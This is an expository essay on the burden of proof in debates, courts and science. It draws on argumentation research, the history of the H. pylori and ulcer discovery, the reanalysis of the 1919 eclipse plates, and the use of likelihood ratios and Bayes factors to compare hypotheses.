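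A global burden can fall on both sides. If one person makes a claim and the other merely doubts it, only the first has something to prove. If they defend opposite claims, Walton gives each a burden. He describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, that treated the two sides equally. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. If support for a motion fell from 80% to 70%, its opponents won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. If nobody changed their mind, Walton would say that neither side had met its burden and call the debate a tie. In the American league, the negative would win.

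### Disputes in which nobody accepts the burden

In ordinary arguments, no league assigns the burden of proof, and each side may try to claim the presumption for itself. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper, examines how this happened in French television debates about astrology, telepathy and other paranormal claims. In a 1988 broadcast, the presenter invited the rationalist Yves Galifret to open by stating his position on clairvoyance. Galifret said that he had nothing to prove, since the burden fell on the person making the claim. His opponent, a medium called Dessuart, thought it was "exactly the reverse". He said that mediums were not scientists and could not be expected to explain how their powers worked.

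Dessuart had changed the question, because showing that clairvoyance happens does not require explaining how. Other defenders of the paranormal presented their claims as already established. The parapsychologist Yves Lignon said that he had published experiments and challenged his critic to find the mistake in them. The paper suggests that each side would rather have the other begin, because giving arguments for a claim shows the audience that the claim is open to question.

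The maxim "she who asserts must prove" does not settle who bears the burden of proof. Bodlović (2020) points out in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* that it can place the burden on whoever speaks first, whoever challenges an accepted view, or whoever makes a positive claim. Suppose a woman tells her brother that the cold remedy their whole family takes is useless. The first two readings place the burden on her, because she spoke first and challenged the accepted view, but the third places it on him, because he claims the remedy works.

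It may be more practical to assign the burden of proof by asking who has the evidence. In Bodlović's example, David wrongly claims that he paid for the last round of drinks and that it is Luke's turn to buy. David started the argument, but Luke has the receipt in his pocket, so they will settle the matter fastest if Luke shows it.

The rules can also require both people to defend their own positions. On the standard view that Bodlović describes, each must give reasons if challenged, unless one of the positions is a presumption. But people can then argue about which position is the presumption.

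People seem to dislike outright refusals to give reasons. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) reports an experiment in which 70 Dutch pupils, aged 17 and 18, rated replies in 32 short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit from 120 to 150 kilometres an hour and asks Peter why it should stay at 120. Peter answers that Eric should explain why it should be 150.

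The pupils considered such refusals unreasonable, but less so when the person refusing was defending the status quo or a common opinion. But when someone was accused of something, such as cheating on a partner, the pupils found it about as reasonable for the accused to demand proof as to give an ordinary, unobjectionable reply. Their judgments therefore fit Whately's treatment of accusations better than his treatment of institutions.

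### Who people think has the burden

Psychologists have also tested whether the order of speaking affects where people place the burden. Bailenson and Rips (1996), in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, had people read dialogues between two speakers and choose the one with the greater burden. Readers assigned more of the burden to the speaker who made the first claim. Ending the dialogue with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" sometimes lightened the challenger's burden.

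Bailenson and Rips (1997), in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof*, tested whether speaking first affects who readers think has the burden of proof. They wrote nine dialogues of six statements each and made two versions of every dialogue, with the same claims but a different side opening, so that weaker claims by the first speakers could not explain the result. Each of 48 readers saw one version of each dialogue and chose the speaker who had "got more to do" to prove himself or herself correct. They chose the first speaker 58% of the time. If the order had no effect, a result at least this far from 50% would occur less than 1% of the time.

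A separate group of 23 people rated the claims in isolation on a seven-point scale. The first speakers' claims averaged 3.96 and the second speakers' 3.80, so weaker claims from the first speakers do not explain the result. Just being at the start of an argument seemed to make a claim less convincing. Opening claims averaged 3.09 in isolation, 2.67 in the dialogues, and 2.50 when readers saw one speaker's three claims without the opponent's. The supporting statements did not make the opening claim more convincing, perhaps because they drew attention to its need for support.

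The effect on the burden was small. Over nine dialogues, 58% means choosing the first speaker about five times and the second about four. Readers also had to pick one speaker, even if they thought both had equally much to prove. Asking who has more to do is also closer to asking who is behind in the argument than who should lose if neither proves anything.

It is less clear how much the quality of the arguments mattered. *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (Bailenson, 1997), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that readers' ratings of the middle and final claims correlated significantly with their choice of speaker, but Bailenson and Rips report no significant correlation for the two-sided dialogues.

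Discussing Bailenson's research, Dare and Kingsbury argue that people often assign the burden of proof wrongly, and that even the person who accepts it may be mistaken. Even a strong and consistent tendency in how people assign the burden would therefore not show that they assign it correctly. In one of the dialogues, Pat and Jim disagree about whether baseball has more breaks in the action than other sports. The experimenters chose who spoke first, and that choice has no bearing on who is right.

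## Why science does not assign a burden of proof as courts do

Courts and debating leagues put the burden of proof on one side by design, and many writers assume that one side has the burden in every serious argument. Dare and Kingsbury find this assumption in a modern critical thinking textbook and in much older philosophy. In a dialogue by George Berkeley, for example, Hylas says he will go on believing in matter until someone gives him good reasons not to. Philonous replies that the person who affirms something should prove it. They disagree about who has the burden, and neither considers that they might share it.

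### When an uneven burden is justified

Dare and Kingsbury think that people usually do share the burden. Their argument has four premises:

1. An uneven burden of proof is justified only if it helps a practice achieve its aim.
2. Finding the truth is not the main aim of a trial or a formal debate. A trial protects people's rights, and a debate tests the speakers' skill.
3. Finding the truth is the main aim of science and philosophy.
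4. In general, holding one side to a lower standard of evidence does not help anyone find the truth.

Some writers conclude that in science and philosophy, both sides should normally meet the same standard. A scientist who assumes one theory is true until the evidence against it becomes overwhelming will examine that theory less closely than its rivals, so its mistakes will last longer.

The claim that trials do not aim only at the truth needs the most defence. Dare and Kingsbury describe the case of Chris Fowlie, president of a New Zealand group that campaigned to reform the marijuana laws. Police found marijuana in his pocket and said they had searched him because they smelled it. The judge found that they had searched him without reason, as part of a general sweep, and therefore excluded the marijuana and dismissed the charge. A court concerned only with the truth could have admitted the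 marijuana and recommended proceedings against the police.

Many lawyers think a contest between two partisan sides is a good way to find the truth. Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth". Dare and Kingsbury answer that some cross-examiners owe their fame to discrediting honest witnesses. After the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire, Max Steuer won an acquittal for the owners by destroying the credibility of a key witness, although nobody seriously doubted the prosecution's account.

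These cases show that courts sometimes put other aims above truth. But the rule that excluded Fowlie's marijuana is separate from the burden of proof. A court that admitted every piece of evidence and cared only about accuracy would still need a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. The argument from rights also fits criminal trials better than ordinary civil ones, in which the burden of persuasion matters only if the two sides' accounts are equally probable.

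Uneven burdens also occur outside institutions. Suppose a handyman comes to clear Tim's gutters, but his own ladder is too short. Tim offers him another and says it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury agree that Tim should have to show that the ladder is safe, but their reason is that one kind of mistake is much worse than the other ("better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls"), not that Tim made the claim.

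They also accept two exceptions in which an uneven burden helps people find the truth. The seller of a used car knows its faults better than the buyer but has a motive to hide them, so most communities leave the burden of finding them to the buyer, who has every reason to look hard. Tax law instead requires taxpayers to prove their income, because they keep the records. If they fail to, the tax collector's figure stands.

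The burden depends on motive in one case and on access to information in the other, so the principle gives no quick way to assign it. Each case requires working out which arrangement would reveal more of the truth. The rule about cars also saves the state from policing many small sales, an advantage unrelated to truth.

One might object that ignoring evidence can sometimes make a judgment more accurate. In the 1970s, orchestras began to audition musicians behind a screen. Women's share of the players in the top five American orchestras rose from 5% in 1970 to 25% in 1990, and economists attribute a substantial part of the increase to the screens. Dare and Kingsbury reply that a screen hides the same irrelevant facts about every candidate, whereas an uneven burden of proof favours one side.

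Some philosophers deny that science aims at truth. Bas van Fraassen, for example, thinks it aims at theories that are correct about what people can observe. Dare and Kingsbury say their argument also works with that aim, since favouring one theory doesn't help to achieve it either. They accept that their argument does not apply if science aims only at agreement, however it is reached.

### Deciding and discussing

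The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford gave a different reason in 2007 for keeping the burden of proof out of ordinary discussion. They described a burden as requiring "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted" (quoted in Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012, *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*). A court needs such a threshold because it has to make a practical decision, but the purpose of a discussion is often just to raise or lower someone's degree of belief. If the ten-pair trial moves two friends from a probability of 0.3 that the cold remedy works to 0.5, they have learned something without having to ask whether 0.5 is enough.

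But a burden is uneven when one mistake would be worse than the other, not simply because someone has to decide. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a driver who is late for an appointment and must turn left or right at an unexpected fork in the road. A wrong turn would be equally bad either way, so the same strength of evidence would justify turning left or right. The borrowed ladder is different because a fall is much worse than a blocked gutter. A difference in how bad the two mistakes are also moves the threshold in court away from one half.

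This example also complicates Dare and Kingsbury's account. The driver wants to keep an appointment and cares about the truth of where it is only as a means to that end. A practical aim therefore makes an uneven burden possible but does not guarantee one.

Hahn and Oaksford accuse argumentation theorists, beginning with Whately, of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas to everyday conversation. Walton and Fabrizio Macagno replied in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. They divide an argument into an opening, a middle stage in which people exchange reasons, and a closing. The opening sets the global burden of proof, including the standard of proof, and the closing determines whether anyone has met that burden.

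The main example extends Wigmore's story of the investor. The property owner says an expert town planner expects values in the area to rise. His rival points out that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law. The owner admits this but says many other experts agree with the planner. The duty to answer passes back and forth, but the global burden of convincing the investor stays with the owner.

Walton and Macagno accept that some conversations lack this structure. Negotiators may have nothing to prove, and people discussing where to have dinner take on a burden only once someone makes a proposal. A more serious difficulty is that people seldom agree on an issue or a standard of proof before they argue. Walton and Macagno answer that anyone who calls a remark irrelevant must already assume an issue, and that listeners can work out the issue from the context.

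This only partly answers Hahn and Oaksford. Two people can have a topic without having settled how much proof is enough or who loses if that proof is missing. And because the investor has to decide whether to invest, Hahn and Oaksford could easily agree that he needs a threshold. A better test would be an argument that doesn't require anyone to act, such as two friends disagreeing about why the Roman Empire fell.

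### Having evidence and presenting it

Aijaz and colleagues think that much of the confusion comes from treating two requirements as one. An attitudinal burden requires people to have enough evidence for their view, while a dialectical burden requires them to present evidence in a discussion or a piece of reasoning. In their analogy, a foreign visitor may need to have a visa throughout a stay in the United States but has to show it only at certain moments, such as on arrival.

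The requirement to possess evidence remains after a person has met it and cannot pass to an opponent, whereas the requirement to present evidence can end once it is met or pass to an opponent. For example, if a drill sergeant insists that a recruit is not in pain, and the recruit replies that a girder has just fallen on him, the sergeant must then give a reason for his claim.

When truth is the only aim, Aijaz and colleagues argue, both sides need equally strong evidence. The probability of a claim and the probability of its denial always add up to one:

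P(claim) + P(denial) = 1

The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false add up to 1, so evidence that raises one by 0.2 lowers the other by 0.2. Suppose an inquirer believes a claim only when its probability is at least 0.9. She will believe that a cold remedy works if she thinks the probability that it does is at least 0.9, believe that it doesn't work if she thinks that probability is at most 0.1, and suspend judgment in between. Now suppose she instead presumes that the remedy doesn't work until evidence raises the probability that it does to 0.9. If the evidence raises it only to 0.6, she will believe that the remedy doesn't work while also thinking that it probably does.

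The arithmetic alone does not prove that the standards must be equal. An inquirer could require a probability of 0.9 to believe that a remedy works and only 0.7 to believe that it does not, without contradicting herself. The argument for equal standards needs the further premise that someone who cares only about truth has no reason to mind one mistake more than the other. This is plausible for an idealised inquirer, but Aijaz and colleagues decline to say how much real inquiry is like that. Even if the standards are equal, the claim and its denial may start with different probabilities.

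The burden of presenting evidence can be uneven even when truth is the only aim, because people have limited time. Someone who looks out of the window and says it is raining does not normally have to prove it, but someone who says the Crimean War was faked should give a reason to take the idea seriously. Trying to refute her may be hopeless, since she can dismiss every document as a forgery. Asking whoever has the evidence to produce it can also save time, as with the taxpayer's records or the receipt in Luke's pocket.

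These are rules of thumb, and they depend on what the discussion is for. Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann that he had written an essay to show that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did so himself, the man accused him of lying. Bystanders who want to know who is right can reasonably take Steuermann's word for it. But if Steuermann and the man are trying to reach agreement, Steuermann needs to offer some evidence, which he could easily do by playing from memory if there were a piano in the room.

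Exempting one side from the burden of proof also carries a risk. If the driver at the fork finds good evidence that the appointment is to the left, anyone who disagrees now has to present something new. But Aijaz and colleagues do not think every slight advantage should have this effect. If the evidence favours the left only a little, the driver has no reason to pay less attention to signs pointing right.

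New and established theories need equally good evidence, but only someone proposing a new theory has to present it, which is why people often object that science does put the burden of proof on new theories. An astronomer can assume that the earth is slightly flattened at the poles without going through the evidence again, while anyone who denies it has to make a case. Dare and Kingsbury similarly say that supporters of an established theory have less work to do because earlier researchers have already done it.

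They add that a scientific consensus summarises evidence but is not itself evidence. This seems too strong. Someone who cannot check the studies has a reason to believe the conclusion if most people who have checked them agree. But the consensus is only as good as the evidence behind it, and that evidence has to bear on the point in dispute.

### Bacteria and ulcers

Dare and Kingsbury's main example of a misplaced burden in science concerns peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed excess acid and prescribed antacids or drugs that reduced acid production. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the gastroenterologist Barry Marshall, suspected a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*.

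Warren first saw *H. pylori* in a stomach biopsy in June 1979. In *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori*, Warren (1999) recalls that most people thought the stomach became inflamed first and the bacteria moved in afterward. Medical schools taught that stomach acid quickly killed any swallowed bacteria. Researchers had occasionally reported spiral bacteria in the stomach for a century, but a 1954 study found none.

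Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis*, found curved bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. The bacteria were present in 38 of the 40 patients with active inflammation of the stomach but in only 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, though they thought the bacteria probably helped to cause ulcers.

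The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, one of eight rejections among 67 submissions. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a letter from each man that June. But according to Warren, the journal held up their full paper for months because the editor could not find reviewers who believed it. Marshall and Warren then contacted Martin Skirrow, a British authority on similar bacteria, whose laboratory carried out a small study and sent the results to the journal. Two weeks later, in June 1984, *The Lancet* published the paper unaltered.

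Marshall's manner may not have helped his case. Walter Peterson, one of the doctors who doubted him, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall swallowed the bacteria and developed acute inflammation of the stomach. This was evidence that the bacteria could cause inflammation in a healthy person, but he did not get an ulcer.

Stronger evidence came from Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, which uses an earlier name for the bacterium. They followed 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacteria. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of either cimetidine, which reduces acid, or a compound of bismuth, a metal toxic to the bacteria. For the first ten days, patients also took either an antibiotic or a placebo.

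| | Ulcers that healed | Relapses during 12 months of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Bacteria persisted** | 61% | 84% |
| **Bacteria cleared** | 92% | 21% |

The differences are large, but the groups being compared were not randomly assigned. Cimetidine alone cleared the bacteria from no patients, and cimetidine with the antibiotic cleared them from only 5%. Bismuth with the placebo cleared them from 27%, and bismuth with the antibiotic from 70%. Almost everyone who lost the bacteria had therefore taken bismuth, which might have helped ulcers in some other way.

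An earlier study, which Warren reprints in his thesis, makes that explanation less likely. In one part, 18 infected patients took both bismuth and an antibiotic and had a second biopsy two weeks after stopping treatment. Stomach inflammation had improved in the nine who lost the bacteria and persisted in the nine who did not. The study did not measure whether ulcers returned, but its results suggest that bismuth helped the stomach by killing bacteria.

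In 1994, six years after the larger trial, the US National Institutes of Health issued a consensus statement that made antibiotics the default treatment. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on doctors who treated the acid theory as true until the evidence against it was overwhelming.

The physician Kimball Atwood thinks the doctors' caution was reasonable. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, he points out that the acid theory had good evidence. Drugs that reduced or neutralised acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. These drugs were also safer than antibiotics, and clearing the bacteria turned out to require several drugs at once. In an earlier article that Dare and Kingsbury quote, he wrote that some side effects of the first widely used antibiotic treatment resembled ulcer symptoms.

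Dare and Kingsbury largely accept this point. Doctors had to consider their patients' safety as well as the truth, so they may have been right to ask for more evidence before changing the treatment. But patients' safety is not a reason to keep a report out of a conference, or to think that the bacteria are harmless. It makes little sense to ask the supporters of a new theory for evidence and then not let them present it.

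The evidence for the acid theory also had a gap. The success of acid-reducing drugs showed that acid was involved, but it did not rule out bacteria. Ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors attributed this to an underlying tendency to get ulcers, and Marshall and Warren suggested in 1984 that a bacterial infection might explain the tendency. If doctors had held both views to the same standard, they would have asked what evidence they had that bacteria played no part. The 1954 study was some evidence, but it was weak compared with fresh biopsies in which anyone with the right stain could see the bacteria.

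Atwood also describes a case that makes his own position harder to defend. From 1958, John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. The Greek authorities would not approve his pill, and in 1967 he proposed a trial in which 50 patients would take it and 50 would receive the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand their refusal to approve the pill but not their refusal to test it. They still refused, and he died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began their study.

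Lykoudis had never seen the bacteria he was treating. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably right and suffered an injustice, but also that he closely resembled promoters of useless cures, who also rely on testimonials and ask for trials. Health authorities cannot test every such remedy, so they can reasonably ask for some evidence before paying for a trial. This is a burden of presenting evidence, and a fairly light one would have been enough. It does not justify believing that a remedy is useless, and a trial of 100 patients might well have shown that Lykoudis's worked.

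### Evidence that a court or a journal would refuse

Warren had good reason to believe in the bacteria years before most of his colleagues did. An individual can reasonably believe things that an institution has good reason not to accept. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's organised crime. You would be foolish to insult Wilkinsen after that. The commissioner is much more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false, so Yudkowsky calls the statement rational evidence.

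A court should still not imprison Wilkinsen on the commissioner's word. If courts did this regularly, they might catch many criminals at first. But the power would corrupt commissioners, and real crime bosses would take more care to stay anonymous, so over time more of the people in prison would be innocent. A commenter on the essay adds that such a rule would make the commissioner's statements less believable, because he would have more to gain from lying. The rules of evidence can therefore change how reliable the evidence is.

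Yudkowsky gives the statement that he was wearing white socks on the evening of 18 August 2007 as an example of one that a court would accept but science would not. He could testify to this, and readers can reasonably believe it, but nobody can repeat the observation. He defines "scientific" narrowly, reserving it for generalisations that anyone can test. When a commenter asks whether this excludes a paper about a single supernova, Yudkowsky replies that the data are scientific evidence because astronomers use them to form generalisations, while the fact that a certain telescope recorded a certain explosion is history.

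His main point does not depend on that definition. Scientists want a stock of especially reliable public knowledge, so they set extra conditions for adding to it. These conditions, including the customary significance level of 0.05, are practical choices, and scientists could change them without changing what is true. In this sense science does assign burdens of proof, because an author has to satisfy a journal before it will publish. But a rejection only keeps the claim out of the public stock, and a reader who knows of the evidence should still take it into account.

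### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of these disagreements are mainly about terminology. If two theories must meet the same standard but one needs much more work to meet it, Dare and Kingsbury call the burden equal. Aijaz and colleagues agree with them about what each scientist should do, but call the burden of presenting evidence uneven because they measure it partly by how hard it is to meet.

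The philosopher Michael Rescorla gives another example, in which he introduces himself at a party and a stranger demands proof that his name is Michael. He may reasonably refuse. Rescorla describes this as declining to enter a reasoned discussion, while Aijaz and colleagues describe it as having no significant burden of proof in that conversation. They say it doesn't matter which description one prefers.

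Dare and Kingsbury may not agree with Aijaz and colleagues about everything else. Aijaz and colleagues assume that Dare and Kingsbury were almost certainly discussing the evidence a person must possess. But Dare and Kingsbury define the burden as a rational requirement "to argue for or provide evidence for your position", and say that everyone in a reasoned discussion must give reasons for their claims. Taken literally, this applies even to someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct, whereas Aijaz and colleagues would let that person wait until the challenger gives some reason for doubt. The view that Bodlović described as standard in 2020 is a compromise because it requires both people to give reasons if challenged, except for presumptions.

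The disagreement matters more when a burden of proof is supposed to determine what to believe. Dare and Kingsbury quote the philosopher Michael Scriven, who wrote that atheism is "obligatory in the absence of any evidence" for God's existence. If this means only that believers should present their case first, one can accept it without becoming an atheist. If it means that a lack of evidence obliges people to believe that there is no God, it needs a further premise. Deciding who should speak first does not establish that God's existence was improbable from the start or that the lack of evidence counts against it, and the argument needs one of the two.

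## How rival hypotheses are compared by their predictions

Whether a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how probable that lack would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Other evidence works the same way. Dividing the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under another gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

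E is the evidence, H1 and H2 are the hypotheses, and the vertical line means "supposing". Statisticians call P(E | H1) the likelihood of H1. The British statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the concept in 1921, according to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (Lee and Pawitan, 2020).

In the cold trial, the treated patient recovered first in eight of ten pairs. Suppose H1 says that the treated patient recovers first in seven pairs out of ten on average, and H2 says that the remedy makes no difference. A result of exactly eight pairs is fairly improbable under both hypotheses, but its probability is 0.233 under H1 and only 0.044 under H2, so the trial favours H1 by about 5.3 to 1.

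To see what this does to someone's opinion, write Bayes' theorem for each hypothesis:

P(H1 | E) = P(E | H1) × P(H1) / P(E)

P(H2 | E) = P(E | H2) × P(H2) / P(E)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(E) and leaves the theorem in its odds form:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who gave the remedy a 5% chance of working started with odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the trial's likelihood ratio of 5.3 gives odds of about 0.28 to 1, or a probability of 22%. Someone who started at 50% ends at 84%, because their odds are multiplied by the same number.

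Neither hypothesis has a special role in this formula. If H1 and H2 are swapped, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 to 5.3 instead of 5.3 to 1, and everyone ends up with the same opinion. A person may start out thinking that one hypothesis is much less probable, but the formula has no rule that either side loses by default.

### A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias

The cold trial was easy to analyse because H1 predicted an exact rate, seven pairs in ten. Many hypotheses are vaguer. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets six heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it has some unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely.

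If the coin is fair, all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses are equally probable, and 210 of them contain six heads, so the probability of six heads is 0.205. If the bias is unknown, we average the probability of six heads over every bias the coin might have. To do this without calculus, we can draw eleven numbers at random between 0 and 1. The first number is the coin's probability of heads, and each of the other ten counts as a head if it is smaller than the first. The number of heads then depends only on where the first number ranks among the eleven, and every rank is equally likely. Each possible number of heads, from none to ten, therefore has a probability of 1/11, or 0.091.

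Six heads has a probability of 0.205 if the coin is fair and 0.091 under the rival hypothesis, so it favours the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. This likelihood ratio is called a Bayes factor when, as here, each hypothesis's predictions are averaged over the values it allows for a parameter, in this case the coin's probability of heads.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if any bias is equally likely | Bayes factor |
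|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 6 | 0.205 | 0.091 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 2.1 to 1 for biased |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 9.3 to 1 for biased |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 93 to 1 for biased |

A hypothesis's probabilities for all possible results must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that makes every result equally likely can't give any of them a high probability. If a coin's bias is unknown and every number of heads in ten flips is equally likely, each number has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. Six heads therefore counts against this hypothesis when compared with a more definite rival whose prediction is about right, such as a fair coin. Nine heads favors the unknown bias over the fair coin, but only because a fair coin so rarely lands heads nine times in ten. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, nine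 heads has a probability of 0.387, so the result favors that hypothesis over the unknown bias by about 4.3 to 1.

The table also shows that ten tosses can provide strong evidence of a bias but only weak evidence of fairness. Even five heads out of ten favours the fair coin by only 2.7 to 1, because coins with a slight bias would often give the same result. Fifty heads in a hundred tosses would raise this to about 8 to 1. Evidence for "no effect" can therefore be found, but it usually takes more data.

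Refuting a hypothesis is the extreme case of a likelihood ratio. Lee and Pawitan illustrate this with the claim that all ravens are black. If it is true, the probability of seeing a white raven is zero, so one white raven refutes it. One black raven favours the claim only slightly over the hypothesis that 99% of ravens are black. A thousand ravens chosen at random, all of them black, would favour it by about 23,000 to 1, but would hardly distinguish it from the hypothesis that 99.99% are black.

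### The eclipse of 1919

In May 1919 two British expeditions photographed the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse to find out whether the Sun's gravity bends light. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out three alternatives. Gravity might not affect light at all. It might affect light as it does ordinary matter under Newton's law, which would make a star at the Sun's edge appear 0.87 arcseconds further from the Sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Or Einstein's general theory of relativity might be right, and the shift would be 1.75 arcseconds.

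Einstein had calculated the smaller figure in 1911, before he realised that the Sun's mass also curves the space around it. Dyson and Eddington called it the "Newtonian" value. According to Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, the label is justified because the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar figure in 1804 using only Newtonian physics.

If the photographs were poor, none of the three alternatives would stand by default. Arthur Eddington, who led the expedition to the island of Príncipe off West Africa, had to assume some deflection to work out how one plate was rotated relative to another. He assumed three-quarters of Einstein's value, midway between the Newtonian prediction and Einstein's, to "deal fairly between the two hypotheses".

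The other expedition took two telescopes to Sobral, Brazil. The astronomers photographed the eclipse on glass plates and compared the images with night-time photographs of the same stars.

| Telescope | Eclipse plates used | Deflection at the Sun's edge, in arcseconds | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sobral, 4-inch** | 7 | 1.98 | 0.12 |
| **Príncipe, astrographic** | 2 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| **Sobral, astrographic** | 16 | 0.93, or 1.52 on another assumption | None given |

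A probable error is a range that an error has an even chance of exceeding. Multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation, the measure of spread that scientists now use. For the Príncipe plates this is about 0.445. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the likelihood ratio for Einstein's prediction against the Newtonian one is

exp{[(x − 0.87)² − (x − 1.75)²] / 2s²}

where x is the measured deflection, s is the standard deviation, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Putting in 1.61 and 0.445 gives a power of 1.33 and a ratio of about 3.8 to 1. Anyone who mistakes 0.30 for the standard deviation will get 19 to 1 instead.

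The Príncipe plates were therefore weak evidence for Einstein against Newton, although they favoured Einstein over no deflection by more than 600 to 1. Clouds had covered the Sun for most of the eclipse, and each of the two usable plates showed only five stars. Dyson and colleagues wrote that these plates pointed to Einstein's value "perhaps with some uncertainty". For the 4-inch telescope at Sobral, the same formula favours Einstein over Newton by about 100 million to 1, if the probable error accounts for every source of error.

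Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, call this three-way comparison a "null hypothesis test". But their table shows how surprising the data would be under each of the three predictions, so each serves in turn as the null hypothesis and none is presumed true over the others.

### The discarded plates

The 16 plates from the other Sobral telescope seemed to support Newton, but the astronomers gave them almost no weight. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates deserved about as much weight as the ones from Príncipe, and they accused Eddington of bias towards a theory he already believed.

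The plates were out of focus, probably because the Sun had heated a mirror unevenly. The difficulty was to tell a deflection from a change in the telescope's magnification, since both move stars outward. A change in magnification moves the stars furthest from the Sun the most, while gravity moves the nearest ones the most. With sharp images of enough stars, astronomers can separate the two effects. On these plates they could measure only a combination:

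α + 0.243e = 0.0435

Here α is the deflection at a standard distance from the Sun, e is the change in magnification, and the units are turns of the measuring screw. The estimate of e from the plates was 0.082, which makes α about 0.024, or 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. If the telescope's magnification had not changed, e would be only 0.020, from known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion. α would then be 0.039, or 1.52 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's prediction.

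Earman and Glymour gave the plates a standard deviation of 0.48 arcseconds. With that figure and a deflection of 0.93, the plates favour Newton by about 4.3 to 1, slightly more than enough to cancel the evidence from Príncipe. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody object that 0.48 is only the spread among the individual measurements and omits an error that affected all the plates alike. They calculate a deflection of 0.95 with an uncertainty of at least 0.9, which favours Newton by only about 1.5 to 1. Either way, the results from the 4-inch telescope are decisive. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody combined the results in three ways, including one that used Earman and Glymour's figure, and got averages between 1.82 and 1.93 arcseconds, all about six standard deviations above the Newtonian value.

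The charge of bias against Eddington also seems to be aimed at the wrong man. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, shows from letters and worksheets that the Greenwich astronomers analysed the Sobral plates under Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, while Eddington worked separately on his own. Dyson had doubted Einstein's theory, and wrote afterwards that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In a draft he averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83, very close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington objected because he thought it arbitrary to improve the agreement by mixing in a result that disagreed.

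A note written at Sobral at three in the morning on 30 May, the day after the eclipse, is the best evidence that the astronomers did not reject the plates because of their results. The observers had just developed four of the plates and already doubted that they would get much from them, before anyone had measured a deflection. Eddington's decision to keep his own poor plates is easier to criticise, and Kennefick accepts that another astronomer might have thrown them away.

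In 1979 Geoffrey Harvey of the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the Sobral plates, made with a modern machine. The plates that Dyson had set aside now gave 1.55 arcseconds, with a standard error of 0.34. That result favours Einstein's prediction over Newton's by about 6 to 1.

### Scoring hypotheses on new data

Einstein's theory left nothing to adjust after the eclipse, but most hypotheses contain quantities that researchers have to estimate from data. Fitting those quantities to the data makes it easy for a hypothesis to look better supported than it is. If a coin lands heads six times in ten, the bias that fits best is a 0.6 probability of heads. Under that bias, the probability of six heads is 0.251, compared with 0.205 for a fair coin. But the best-fitting bias will always do at least as well as the fair coin, whatever the tosses show, so we cannot use this comparison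 to tell whether the coin is biased.

One remedy is to average over the possible biases, as the Bayes factor does. Another is to test each hypothesis on data not used to fit it. We can score probabilistic predictions on such data with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. We add the scores for successive tosses, and a total closer to zero is better.

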